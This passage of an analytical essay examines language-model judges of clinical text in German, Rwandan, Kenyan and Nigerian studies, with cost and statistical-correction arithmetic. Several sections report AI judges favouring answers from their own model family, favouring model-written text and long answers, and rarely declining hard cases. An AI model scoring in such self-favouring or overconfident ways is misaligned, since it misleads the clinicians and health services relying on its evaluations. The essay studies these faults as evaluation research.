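In November 2026, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of these ways of judging, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six open-weight judges, including MedGemma and the larger GPT-OSS, on four sets of German texts from a university hospital. Clinicians had already assessed all the texts.

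The judges scored summaries of medical reports and nursing records, mostly on a scale of 1 to 5. They also chose between a doctor's and a model's discharge summary for the same patient, and looked for errors in letters that explained cancer treatment to patients. Pakull and colleagues then picked one well-performing judge for each task and worked out which decisions would change if that judge replaced the clinicians.

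| Task | Texts | Judge | Result of replacing the clinicians (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a summary | 202 summaries | GPT-OSS with examples | A different score in 57.2% of decisions (48.5 to 64.8) |
| Choose the better text | 35 pairs | GPT-OSS with examples | A different winner in 41.7% of comparisons (26.9 to 58.4) |
| Find serious errors | 710 sections | Qwen3 with detailed rules | 10.2% of errors missed (5 to 18) |

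The first figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it includes one-point differences, which the Rwandan doctors could leave unresolved. But the differences mostly went in one direction. On the report summaries, GPT-OSS scored brevity 1.31 points too high, accuracy 0.66 points too high and thoroughness 0.48 points too low. Four of the five AI judges in the Rwandan study were also too lenient on irrelevant content, so AI judges in both countries were too lenient on wordy text.

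The usual measures of agreement would have hidden much of this. On the report summaries, the judges reached between 0.62 and 0.87 on Gwet's coefficient, another measure that corrects for chance, even though all of them were significantly further from the clinicians' median scores than individual clinicians were. The judges' scores also differed most from the clinicians' where the clinicians agreed unanimously, which is where a different score is hardest to justify.

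The clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and considered the rest equal. GPT-OSS chose the human's in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%. When swapping the order of the two summaries changed their verdicts, all six judges tended to switch to the model's summary. MedGemma switched to the model's in 32% of cases and to the human's in 2%.

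One of the Qwen3 models had written the summaries, but other judges favoured them even more than it did. Pakull and colleagues therefore suspect that the judges favour features common to most model-written text, rather than recognising their own work. The same bias could have affected the judges in Rwanda, where the doctors scored other clinicians' answers more generously than the judges did. It would be harder to notice there because the doctors also preferred the models' answers.

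Qwen3 missed 10.2% of serious errors, the lowest rate in the audit, but it raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest overall agreement with the clinicians on this task. With the same detailed rules, MedGemma missed 87%. All the judges answered the same yes-or-no question, whether a section contained an error, so these results are further evidence that a simple verdict isn't enough when the judge has to work out for itself what is wrong.

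Williams and colleagues hope that a fuller prompt might narrow the gap, and the audit also tested this. Adding detailed rules made the 1-to-5 scores less accurate for every judge. Adding examples helped most judges, but it lowered one Qwen3 model's detection rate for serious errors by 14.8 percentage points. No prompt improved any judge on all three tasks.

One result is weaker evidence against the Rwandan finding on demographic bias than it appears. Most of the judges were more than 92% accurate at deciding whether nursing records and their summaries contained stigmatising language. Such language was rare, so high accuracy doesn't show that a judge can find it.

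The question was also narrower than the Rwandan study's. A judge that is good at finding insulting descriptions of patients might still miss unfair assumptions that the text doesn't state.

### Newer judges

Better models may eventually make some of these differences matter less, but newer judges have had mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash came close to German physicians when it had an exam question with a known answer, but GPT-5.5 did poorly in Afrasyab's test, where it had to decide what a safe reply would be.

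The newer judges also have some of the faults of earlier ones. Philipp and colleagues compared five of their judges with judges from other model families and found that four favoured their own answers. The judges could decline to give a verdict if they weren't sure, but seven of the nine did so in no more than 0.51% of cases. Physicians declined more often on questions they found difficult. A health service can't count on a judge to recognise hard cases and pass them on to a doctor.

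The Rwandan comparison would be easy to rerun with a current model because the data are public. At the price Williams and colleagues paid for Claude, scoring all roughly 3,000 answers once would cost about $360. A run with the original prompt would show how much the models alone had improved. A second run with a list of criteria for each question would show how much of the gap came from the general rubric.

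A model released after the doctors' scores became public might have learned from them in training. Its agreement with those scores would then be weak evidence of how closely it would match doctors on new answers. Testing it on a new sample, with the doctors' scores kept private, would guard against this.

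## Whether local clinicians are the right standard

The Rwandan study compared every AI judge's scores with scores agreed by six doctors from one hospital. Its main conclusion is that the judges' scores are wrong because they differ from the doctors' scores. This assumes that the doctors' scores show how good an answer is.

GPT-5's and Gemini's scores clearly differ from the doctors' scores, though the evidence is weaker for Claude. It is much harder to show that the doctors' scores measure how good an answer is, and Williams and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. They concede that medicine has no full definition of a correct answer and that a model might disagree with doctors because it is closer to the truth. They call comparisons with human experts "at best sub-optimal, if not profoundly flawed".

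Even if the doctors were wrong, the study would still show that at least one of the AI models is a poor judge. GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answers with the same rubric, but Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were about 18 times GPT-5's (5.81 ÷ 0.33), so they can't both be right.

That reasoning doesn't work for demographic bias, because the AI judges agreed with one another that there was almost none. The only evidence that they were wrong is that the doctors saw some. The study's most serious warning is therefore the one that depends most on the doctors' judgment.

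### Reasons to doubt the doctors' scores

The doctors had three to five years of clinical experience, and their scores agreed only moderately even after discussion. The equivalence test requires their average scores to be very accurate. If the doctors scored a criterion 0.30 points too generously on average, a judge that scored it perfectly would fall outside the 0.20-point margin and could count as harsh.

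In the earlier benchmark, the same six doctors gave the scores that showed models writing better answers than local clinicians. Anyone who distrusts the doctors' scores therefore can't use that result to argue that models know more and may also be better at marking answers. The doctors also gave high marks to those better answers, so they could recognise good advice that their colleagues hadn't written.

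The Kenyan study of nurses' questions avoids this circularity because its raters were a separate, more experienced group of family physicians. Mwaniki and colleagues collected 7,606 case descriptions from 145 nurses in three counties. Fifty-one medical graduates wrote answers by hand, typically taking 10 to 15 minutes for each. The physicians then scored a sample of these answers alongside answers from five models.

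The physicians, local doctors with more experience than the frontline clinicians, also scored the models' answers above the clinicians' on 9 of the 11 criteria. On the severity of possible harm, where a higher score means a safer answer, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68. The best model, OpenAI's o3, even scored higher than the clinicians on fit with local culture and resources, 4.86 to 4.33.

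The comparison favoured the models in one respect. The clinicians were advising a nurse and could assume that she knew the basics, whereas the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. A short answer could be right for the nurse and still lose marks for omissions. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that some low scores may reflect sensible allowances for medicine supplies, patients' costs and workload.

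The physicians were experienced, but they didn't agree closely either. Their weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.31 for Gemini's, depending on the criterion. The Kenyan results make it more plausible that a model knows more medicine than a frontline doctor, but they don't show that a model is better at marking, because no model marked any answers.

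### A drug dose and an unfair assumption

The correct dose of a drug depends on the drug, the illness and the patient, not on what doctors think it is. If six doctors all misremember the dose, a model trained on the dosing tables may still be right.

A referral can also be right or wrong, but that depends on facts about Rwanda that the raters know from their daily work. The hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre chose them to represent frontline judgement, and a professor from abroad could easily be a worse choice for questions like this.

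Butaro District Hospital is in Burera district, but the health workers' questions came from four other districts, two of them in the south and east of the country. The doctors may therefore not know what health centres in those districts stock.

Demographic bias involves values as well as facts. Researchers could find out whether poor patients go untreated after a certain kind of advice, but no experiment can settle whether it is unfair to assume that a woman's husband will decide for her. If women in a village find an answer demeaning, that is a large part of what makes it demeaning, and knowing more medicine wouldn't make a model a better judge of that than they are.

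This is the best argument for a Rwandan standard, but it supports using patients as the standard more than doctors, because a hospital doctor isn't a poor farmer or a 16-year-old who wants contraception. Local people can also share a prejudice. If most adults in a district think an unmarried girl should bring a parent, doctors who grew up there might all give a 5 to an answer that sends her away. The girl herself may not notice the unfairness, because she never sees the answer a boy would get.

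A judge's disagreement with the doctors therefore means different things on different criteria. If they disagree about a dose, someone can look up the correct one. The doctors are probably right when the disagreement is about local services. If it is about bias, the judge may have missed something important, but six doctors are not enough to decide what counts as fair.

### Four verdicts on the same care plans

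The choice of standard can change a study's result, as *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, a health worker drafted a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Three university doctors rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written records.

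| Standard | Effect of the AI feedback |
|---|---|
| The health workers' own opinion | In 95% of visits, they reported that it helped them provide better care |
| University doctors who read the records of 59 patients | The share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points |
| Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients | The share fell by 3.6 points, which could be chance |
| Laboratory tests for three common conditions | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and no clear rise in cases found |

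Across the larger group of patients whose plans they rated, the physicians saw only small gains. The rate of missing medicines fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the diagnoses didn't improve.

Much of the gap between the two groups of doctors seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. The feedback led health workers to do more about it, and the university doctors rated this more favorably than the physicians did. The university doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, but the physicians had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that the extra treatment would work. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. They chose the 59 patients because the physicians' harm ratings were high or had changed a lot, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

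The Rwandan doctors, the university doctors and the AI judges all read about patients they had never met. Even perfect agreement among them wouldn't rule out a fault that only someone in the room with the patient could notice.

The laboratory tests were the most objective standard in the Nigerian study, but they covered only malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. They can't show whether an answer was clear, complete or fair.

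### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Another option is to follow patients and see whether they get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

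The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work doctors do, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

Six family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the care with AI Consult more highly. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the tool had no clear effect on treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. These results support very different headlines. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with the ratings, while WEMU's *This AI tool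 promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) focuses on whether patients benefited.

WEMU's story, from the American broadcaster NPR, mentions a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. This could mislead readers, because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, at 2.2% against 2.0%. The 23% is the fall in the odds of failure after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians.

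The adjustment matters because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
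| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise, so the tool may have had no effect.

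The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which required about 9,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of both the trial and the Rwandan study, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

That number must refer to a smaller effect than 23%, or to rarer events such as deaths. Under the trial's original assumptions, confirming a fall from 2% to about 1.5% would take roughly 45,000 patients. A trial of either size would be far too large for a health service to repeat each time it changed its model. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

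Using outcomes as the standard still involved doctors' judgement. Two of the family physicians read a summary of each possible treatment failure and decided whether it counted. Deaths and hospital admissions need less interpretation, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted.

The trial offers some evidence about who is right when an AI system and a frontline clinician disagree. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases, so they apparently often preferred the AI's advice to what the officers did. However, the physicians were also judging from records, which the Nigerian results show can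 matter a lot.

Researchers could also use outcomes to test an AI judge directly. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the AI's advice, the patients' outcomes and the physicians' ratings for the 2,000 visits. Researchers could have a judge score the same visits and see whether its scores or the physicians' ratings better predict treatment failure. If those visits are typical, about 40 of them ended in treatment failure, so the test would detect only a large difference.

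### More raters, guidelines, specialists and patients

A health service that can't wait for a large trial has cheaper options, the most direct being to have many doctors score each answer independently. Suppose four out of ten doctors give an answer a 3, three give it a 4 and three give it a 5. A judge's score of 3 is well below the average of 3.9, but it matches the score four of the doctors gave. If only two doctors had rated the answer, and they gave it a 4 and a 5, the same judge would look harsh.

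Having ten doctors rate all of the roughly 3,000 Rwandan answers would cost about $278,000 at the $9.17 per answer that Williams and colleagues report. Having them rate a sample of 300 would cost about $27,500 and would be enough to show how often a judge's score falls outside the range of the doctors' scores. But as Williams and colleagues point out, the range of medical opinion doesn't show which opinion is correct.

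Clinical guidelines come closer to showing that, at least for doses and standard treatments. The panels that write them normally review published research first, whereas the Rwandan doctors mainly had one another's opinions. But guidelines leave many unusual cases to a clinician's judgement, and many poorer countries have no complete set. Somebody would also have to turn them into criteria for each question. At an hour per case, the time the Japanese HealthBench team allowed its physicians, the 524 Rwandan questions would take about 13 weeks of full-time work.

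Specialists could settle some of the difficult medical questions, but they are scarce. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians of any kind per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Marking answers takes specialists away from patients, so it makes sense to save them for cases where an AI judge and the local doctors disagree about a medical fact that no guideline covers.

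Patients are easier to reach, but they usually can't tell when a clinician has missed a diagnosis. In the Kenyan trial, 826 patients answered a satisfaction survey, and the median score was 4 out of 5 both with and without AI Consult, a tool the patients never saw.

Women, teenagers and poor farmers can say whether advice is respectful, affordable and fair, which is the information the Rwandan study most needs. Researchers could read groups of them a mix of answers that the doctors marked down for bias and answers that the doctors considered fair. If the groups objected to the same answers as the doctors, the case against the AI judges would be much stronger. Health workers could test clarity by reading an answer and explaining what they would do next.

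### The recorded consultations in Rwanda

A separate Rwandan study of referrals could show how well doctors' judgements of a text hold up once they learn what happened to the patient. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes referral mistakes in which some patients reach a clinic too late and others go there unnecessarily.

Menon and colleagues planned to record 800 real consultations by community health workers in the districts of Nyabihu and Musanze. A language model receives an English transcript without the worker's decision. It decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Its output does not affect the patient's care.

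Panels of three general practitioners judge the referral decisions twice. They first see only the transcript, just as the doctors in the judging study saw only text. They then learn how the patient was 5 or 14 days later, and what the health centre found if the patient went there. If the panels often change their minds, doctors' opinions of a text are a weak standard for judging referrals made by either a person or a model.

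The study's sample size calculation shows how easily researchers can treat doctors' scores as the truth. Menon and colleagues assumed that general practitioners make the correct referral decision in 73.3% of cases and Gemini-2 in 92.0%. Both figures come from the earlier benchmark, where the doctors had scored how well written answers fitted medical consensus and nobody had checked any referrals.

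Recruitment began in July 2025, and Menon and colleagues expected results late that year. They don't appear to have published any by early December 2026.

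## What the cost saving allows

A health service that gives out AI advice has to check it, even if doctors' scores are imperfect, and the price determines how much it can check. Williams and colleagues put the cost of human evaluation at $9.17 per answer. Claude, their most expensive AI judge, cost 12.2 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda and 11.8 cents in English, about 75 and 78 times less.

### What the 75-fold figure compares

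It isn't clear what the $9.17 paid for. Williams and colleagues give it as the price per response, but Rutunda and colleagues, describing the same payments, give it as the price per question–answer pair. They often use that term for a question with its whole set of answers, and an English question had six answers. Two doctors also scored each answer, so the cost of human scoring could be double what one doctor received.

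| If $9.17 paid one doctor to score | Human cost relative to Claude, one doctor per answer | Two doctors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75 times | 150 times |
| All six answers to a question | 13 times | 25 times |

General practitioners earned $5.43 for writing an answer, so $9.17 for scoring a single answer seems high, which makes the second row plausible. The calculations below use $9.17 per answer, as Williams and colleagues do. If the payment covered six answers, the human costs would be about a sixth as large.

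Claude's 12.2 cents covers only running the model. Somebody also has to write the prompt, connect the judge to the advice service and pay for a reliable internet connection. An open-weight judge needs a computer to run on, and Williams and colleagues rented one from Google for MedGemma. If such a machine cost $5 an hour, it would cost about $44,000 a year. That would be about 4 cents per answer for a service with a million answers a year, but $44 per answer for one with a thousand.

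Doctors also have to check the judge, and recheck it when the model, the rubric or the language changes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that running costs aren't the only obstacle to using judges widely, and suggest testing judges under the restrictions common in poorer health systems.

An AI judge costs much less than a doctor, but a service that had Claude score every answer would spend far more on checking the advice than on producing it. A model's answer in Kinyarwanda cost 0.44 cents in the benchmark, and Claude's evaluation cost about 28 times as much. In Kenya, AI Consult cost 4 cents per patient, according to WEMU, a third of the price of one Claude evaluation.

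### Fifteen million answers a year

Rutunda and colleagues use Rwanda to show why doctors can't check every answer. If each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question a day for 250 working days, the service would produce 15 million answers a year.

| Who checks the answers | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Clinicians check all of them | $138 million |
| Clinicians check all of them at a tenth of the rate | $13.8 million |
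| Claude checks all of them | $1.8 million |
| Claude checks all of them and clinicians also check a random 2% | $4.6 million |
| Claude checks a random 100,000 and clinicians a random 12,000 | $0.12 million |

The number of workers is realistic. KT Press' *Bill Gates Tours Rwanda Health Initiatives in Mwulire* (2026) gives a count of 58,298, which would lower the first four costs by about 3%.

Rutunda and colleagues put the figure at over $13 million because they assume a tenth of the study's rate. They don't explain that assumption, but they suspect that a consulting premium inflated the pay of the clinicians who wrote answers, and it may have inflated the raters' pay too. If a health service could get doctors' scores for 92 cents, Claude would be only 7.5 times cheaper.

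Doctors' time may be harder to find than the money. If scoring an answer takes five minutes, scoring 15 million answers would take 1.25 million hours, or about 625 doctors working full time for a year. Scoring a random 2% of the answers would take 12 or 13 doctors.

The 2% scheme costs $1.8 million for Claude and $2.8 million for 300,000 human evaluations. It samples more answers than a ministry needs to track the average quality of the advice, because the precision of an average depends on the number of answers sampled and hardly at all on their share of the total. If scores typically vary by about a point, the 1,000 answers a month budgeted for in the last row of the table give a monthly average accurate to within about 0.06 points.

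A larger sample helps find rare problems. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers would turn up about 30 times among 300,000 answers but only about once among 12,000. Having a judge score every answer makes sense only if the service wants to catch individual bad answers, and the Rwandan results support that use least.

### From screening models to replacing clinicians

Williams and colleagues conclude that AI juries might be justifiable for uses that can tolerate imprecision, such as rejecting grossly inappropriate models. Having Claude score one model's answers to the 524 Rwandan questions would cost about $64, compared with about $4,800 for one doctor's scores. A fixed pass mark would be risky, since Gemini would pass nearly any model and GPT-5 might reject a good one. It would be safer to have the judge also score the public answers from Gemini-2 and Meditron, which the doctors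 rated at 4.56 and 3.99 in English. A new model that scored well below Meditron could then be dropped without a doctor's review. Doctors would still need to check any model that passed, especially for bias.

The saving is probably most useful for comparing versions of one system, which a team may need to do every week. A year of weekly rounds, each with 524 answers, would cost about $3,300 with Claude and $250,000 with a doctor. Pakull and colleagues think a judge with a known bias may still rank versions consistently if the team keeps the evaluation method fixed and reports the bias with the scores. The high agreement between repeat runs in Rwanda supports this. But Claude and Gemini strongly favour long answers, so the team should also compare the versions' length and have doctors read a sample before release. If the judge's developer withdraws it, the replacement has to score the old version's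 answers again.

A live service could use a judge to detect changes in its average scores. If the average for omissions fell from 4.5 to 4.2 in a month, someone should find out why. The cause might be a change in the model or a malaria outbreak that changed what people were asking. Sending the service the same set of test questions every week would help distinguish the two. Pakull and colleagues also recommend storing the judge's version and prompt with every score, so that an auditor can later check whether the judge itself changed.

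The Rwandan evidence is weaker for live monitoring than for comparing versions. The judges scored single answers to questions that nurses had already screened, but a real exchange may take several messages. Williams and colleagues point out that a list of high bridges can be a dangerous answer if the user has just mentioned losing a job. A judge that reads only the last question and answer would miss the danger.

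Williams and colleagues consider it premature to phase out clinicians completely. Collaco and colleagues had better results, with the Mayo Clinic's judge agreeing closely with physicians, but they still warn against treating this agreement as proof that the judge is equivalent to a physician. They expect AI judges to be less reliable when a decision is subjective or depends on context, as decisions about fairness usually do.

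### When clinicians see only flagged answers

One compromise is to have the judge screen every answer and send clinicians only those it flags. Pakull and colleagues support this use of judges, but they point out that clinicians cannot catch errors in answers the judge fails to flag.

For demographic bias, the limit in Rwanda would be close to zero. If 5% of the 15 million answers a year were biased, a judge that never flagged bias would send none of those 750,000 to a clinician for that reason. Clinicians might come across a few among answers flagged for other faults.

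Even a good judge would raise many false alarms at this scale. Suppose 1% of the answers contain a serious error and the judge is as accurate as the Mayo Clinic's, which caught 90% of wrong responses and wrongly flagged 5.4% of correct ones. About six in seven of the answers it flagged would have no serious error, and it would miss a tenth of the answers that did.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
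| 150,000 answers with a serious error | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| 14,850,000 sound answers | 800,000 | 14,050,000 |

Only about one in seven flagged answers would contain an error, because sound answers are much more common than flawed ones. Reading all the flagged answers would cost $8.6 million, about three times as much as reading a random 2%, and would still not find the 15,000 errors that the judge missed.

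Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of all answers, including those the judge didn't flag. If one answer in 1,000 has a certain fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Having clinicians read that many would cost about $27,500. A service can still have them read a larger share of the flagged answers, as long as it weights the flagged and unflagged groups by their true sizes when calculating an overall rate.

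Bias also needs its own tests. A service can change a patient's age or sex and compare the advice, or it can mix into the judge's normal work some answers that people have already identified as biased. Having Claude score 100 of these answers would cost about $12 and show how many it misses. A service should do this before it relies on the judge's scores for fairness, and repeat it after any change to the prompt.

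### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A random sample of human scores can also be used to correct a judge's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways of doing this. One of them, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on answers that people have also scored and subtracts it from the judge's result for all the other answers:

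corrected rate = judge's rate − (judge's rate in the sample − clinicians' rate in the sample)

Suppose 10% of answers leave out something important. The judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, which is 13.5% of all answers. In a random sample of 1,000, the judge flags 135 and the clinicians flag 100, so the judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from its 13.5% for all answers gives a corrected rate of 10%.

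The clinicians' sample alone would also give 10%, but adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 human scores, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points for clinicians alone. The correction lowers it to 1.4 points if the judge has scored a very large number of other answers. A refined version of the correction, which gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, lowers it to 1.2 points. Clinicians alone would have to score about 2,260 answers to match that.

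Under the refined version, a service can save at most a fraction r² of its human scores, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians'. In this example r is 0.75, so the service needs 56% fewer human scores. In Rwanda the average kappa between a model and a clinician was 0.22. If that were a correlation, the saving would be about 5%.

This is probably too pessimistic, because steady harshness also lowers kappa, and the correction removes it. Steady harshness doesn't affect the average tau-b of 0.24, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. That would give a saving of about 14%. So although Claude is 75 times cheaper than a doctor, a ministry that wants to know how doctors would rate its advice may still need nearly as many doctors' scores as it would without Claude.

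The judge does not improve the estimate of demographic bias. If it flags no answers and the clinicians flag 5% of the sample, the corrected rate is 0 − (0 − 5%), or 5%, with the same margin of error as the clinicians' ratings alone.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, fails completely in this case. Medical researchers use corrections of this kind to estimate how common a disease is when a test makes mistakes:

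true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers it doesn't flag. A judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction.

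All these methods depend on the sample of answers that people score. Chen and colleagues assume that this sample is random, so the correction would be wrong if clinicians had read only flagged answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrections become unstable when the sample is small, and that sharing one correction between different models is risky. This second problem matters for a service that changes its model. Gemini is biased towards answers from its own family, so a correction based on GPT-4o's answers wouldn't remove that bias from Gemini's scores for Gemini-2.

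### AI tools in Rwandan clinics

Rwanda will soon need checks of this kind. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a pilot programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The programme starts in Rwanda, where more than 50 clinics will test the technology. Andrew Muhire of the health ministry told the Associated Press that the tools should strengthen clinical judgement, not replace it.

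OpenAI promises to learn openly and to measure success by improvements in care, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how anyone will check the tools' answers. Audace Niyonkuru, who heads Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to effective care. If the tools work in Kinyarwanda, any AI judge would have to as well. That adds little cost, but most of the judges in the Rwandan study agreed less with the doctors when judging in Kinyarwanda.

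Other projects in the region rely on people for these checks. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that had used an AI tool between July and September 2024. They found invented content in 50 (3.4%), most often a wrongly expanded acronym or drug name. At the Rwandan rate, one doctor's review of that many records would cost about $13,500. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*, 45 clinicians in Rwanda are trying out OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, to find where its advice doesn't suit local needs and resources, for example because it assumes a drug approved in the United States.

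The Rwandan clinics could afford a scheme in which Claude scores every answer and clinicians score a random 2%. If 50 clinics each used a tool for 40 patients a day, they would produce 500,000 answers a year. Claude's scoring would cost $61,000 and the clinicians' scoring $92,000. At 1,000 clinics the scheme would cost about $3.1 million a year, or 12% of the programme's annual budget if its $50 million is spread over two years, as the Associated Press reports. Having clinicians score every answer at those 1,000 clinics would cost $92 million a year, more than the budget for the whole programme.

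If the tools run on OpenAI's models, the judge should come from another company, since GPT-5 favoured answers from its own model family in the Rwandan study. The clinics would also need their own sample of doctors' scores. Their staff have more training than community health workers and will probably ask different questions, so a correction based on the existing Rwandan data might not fit.
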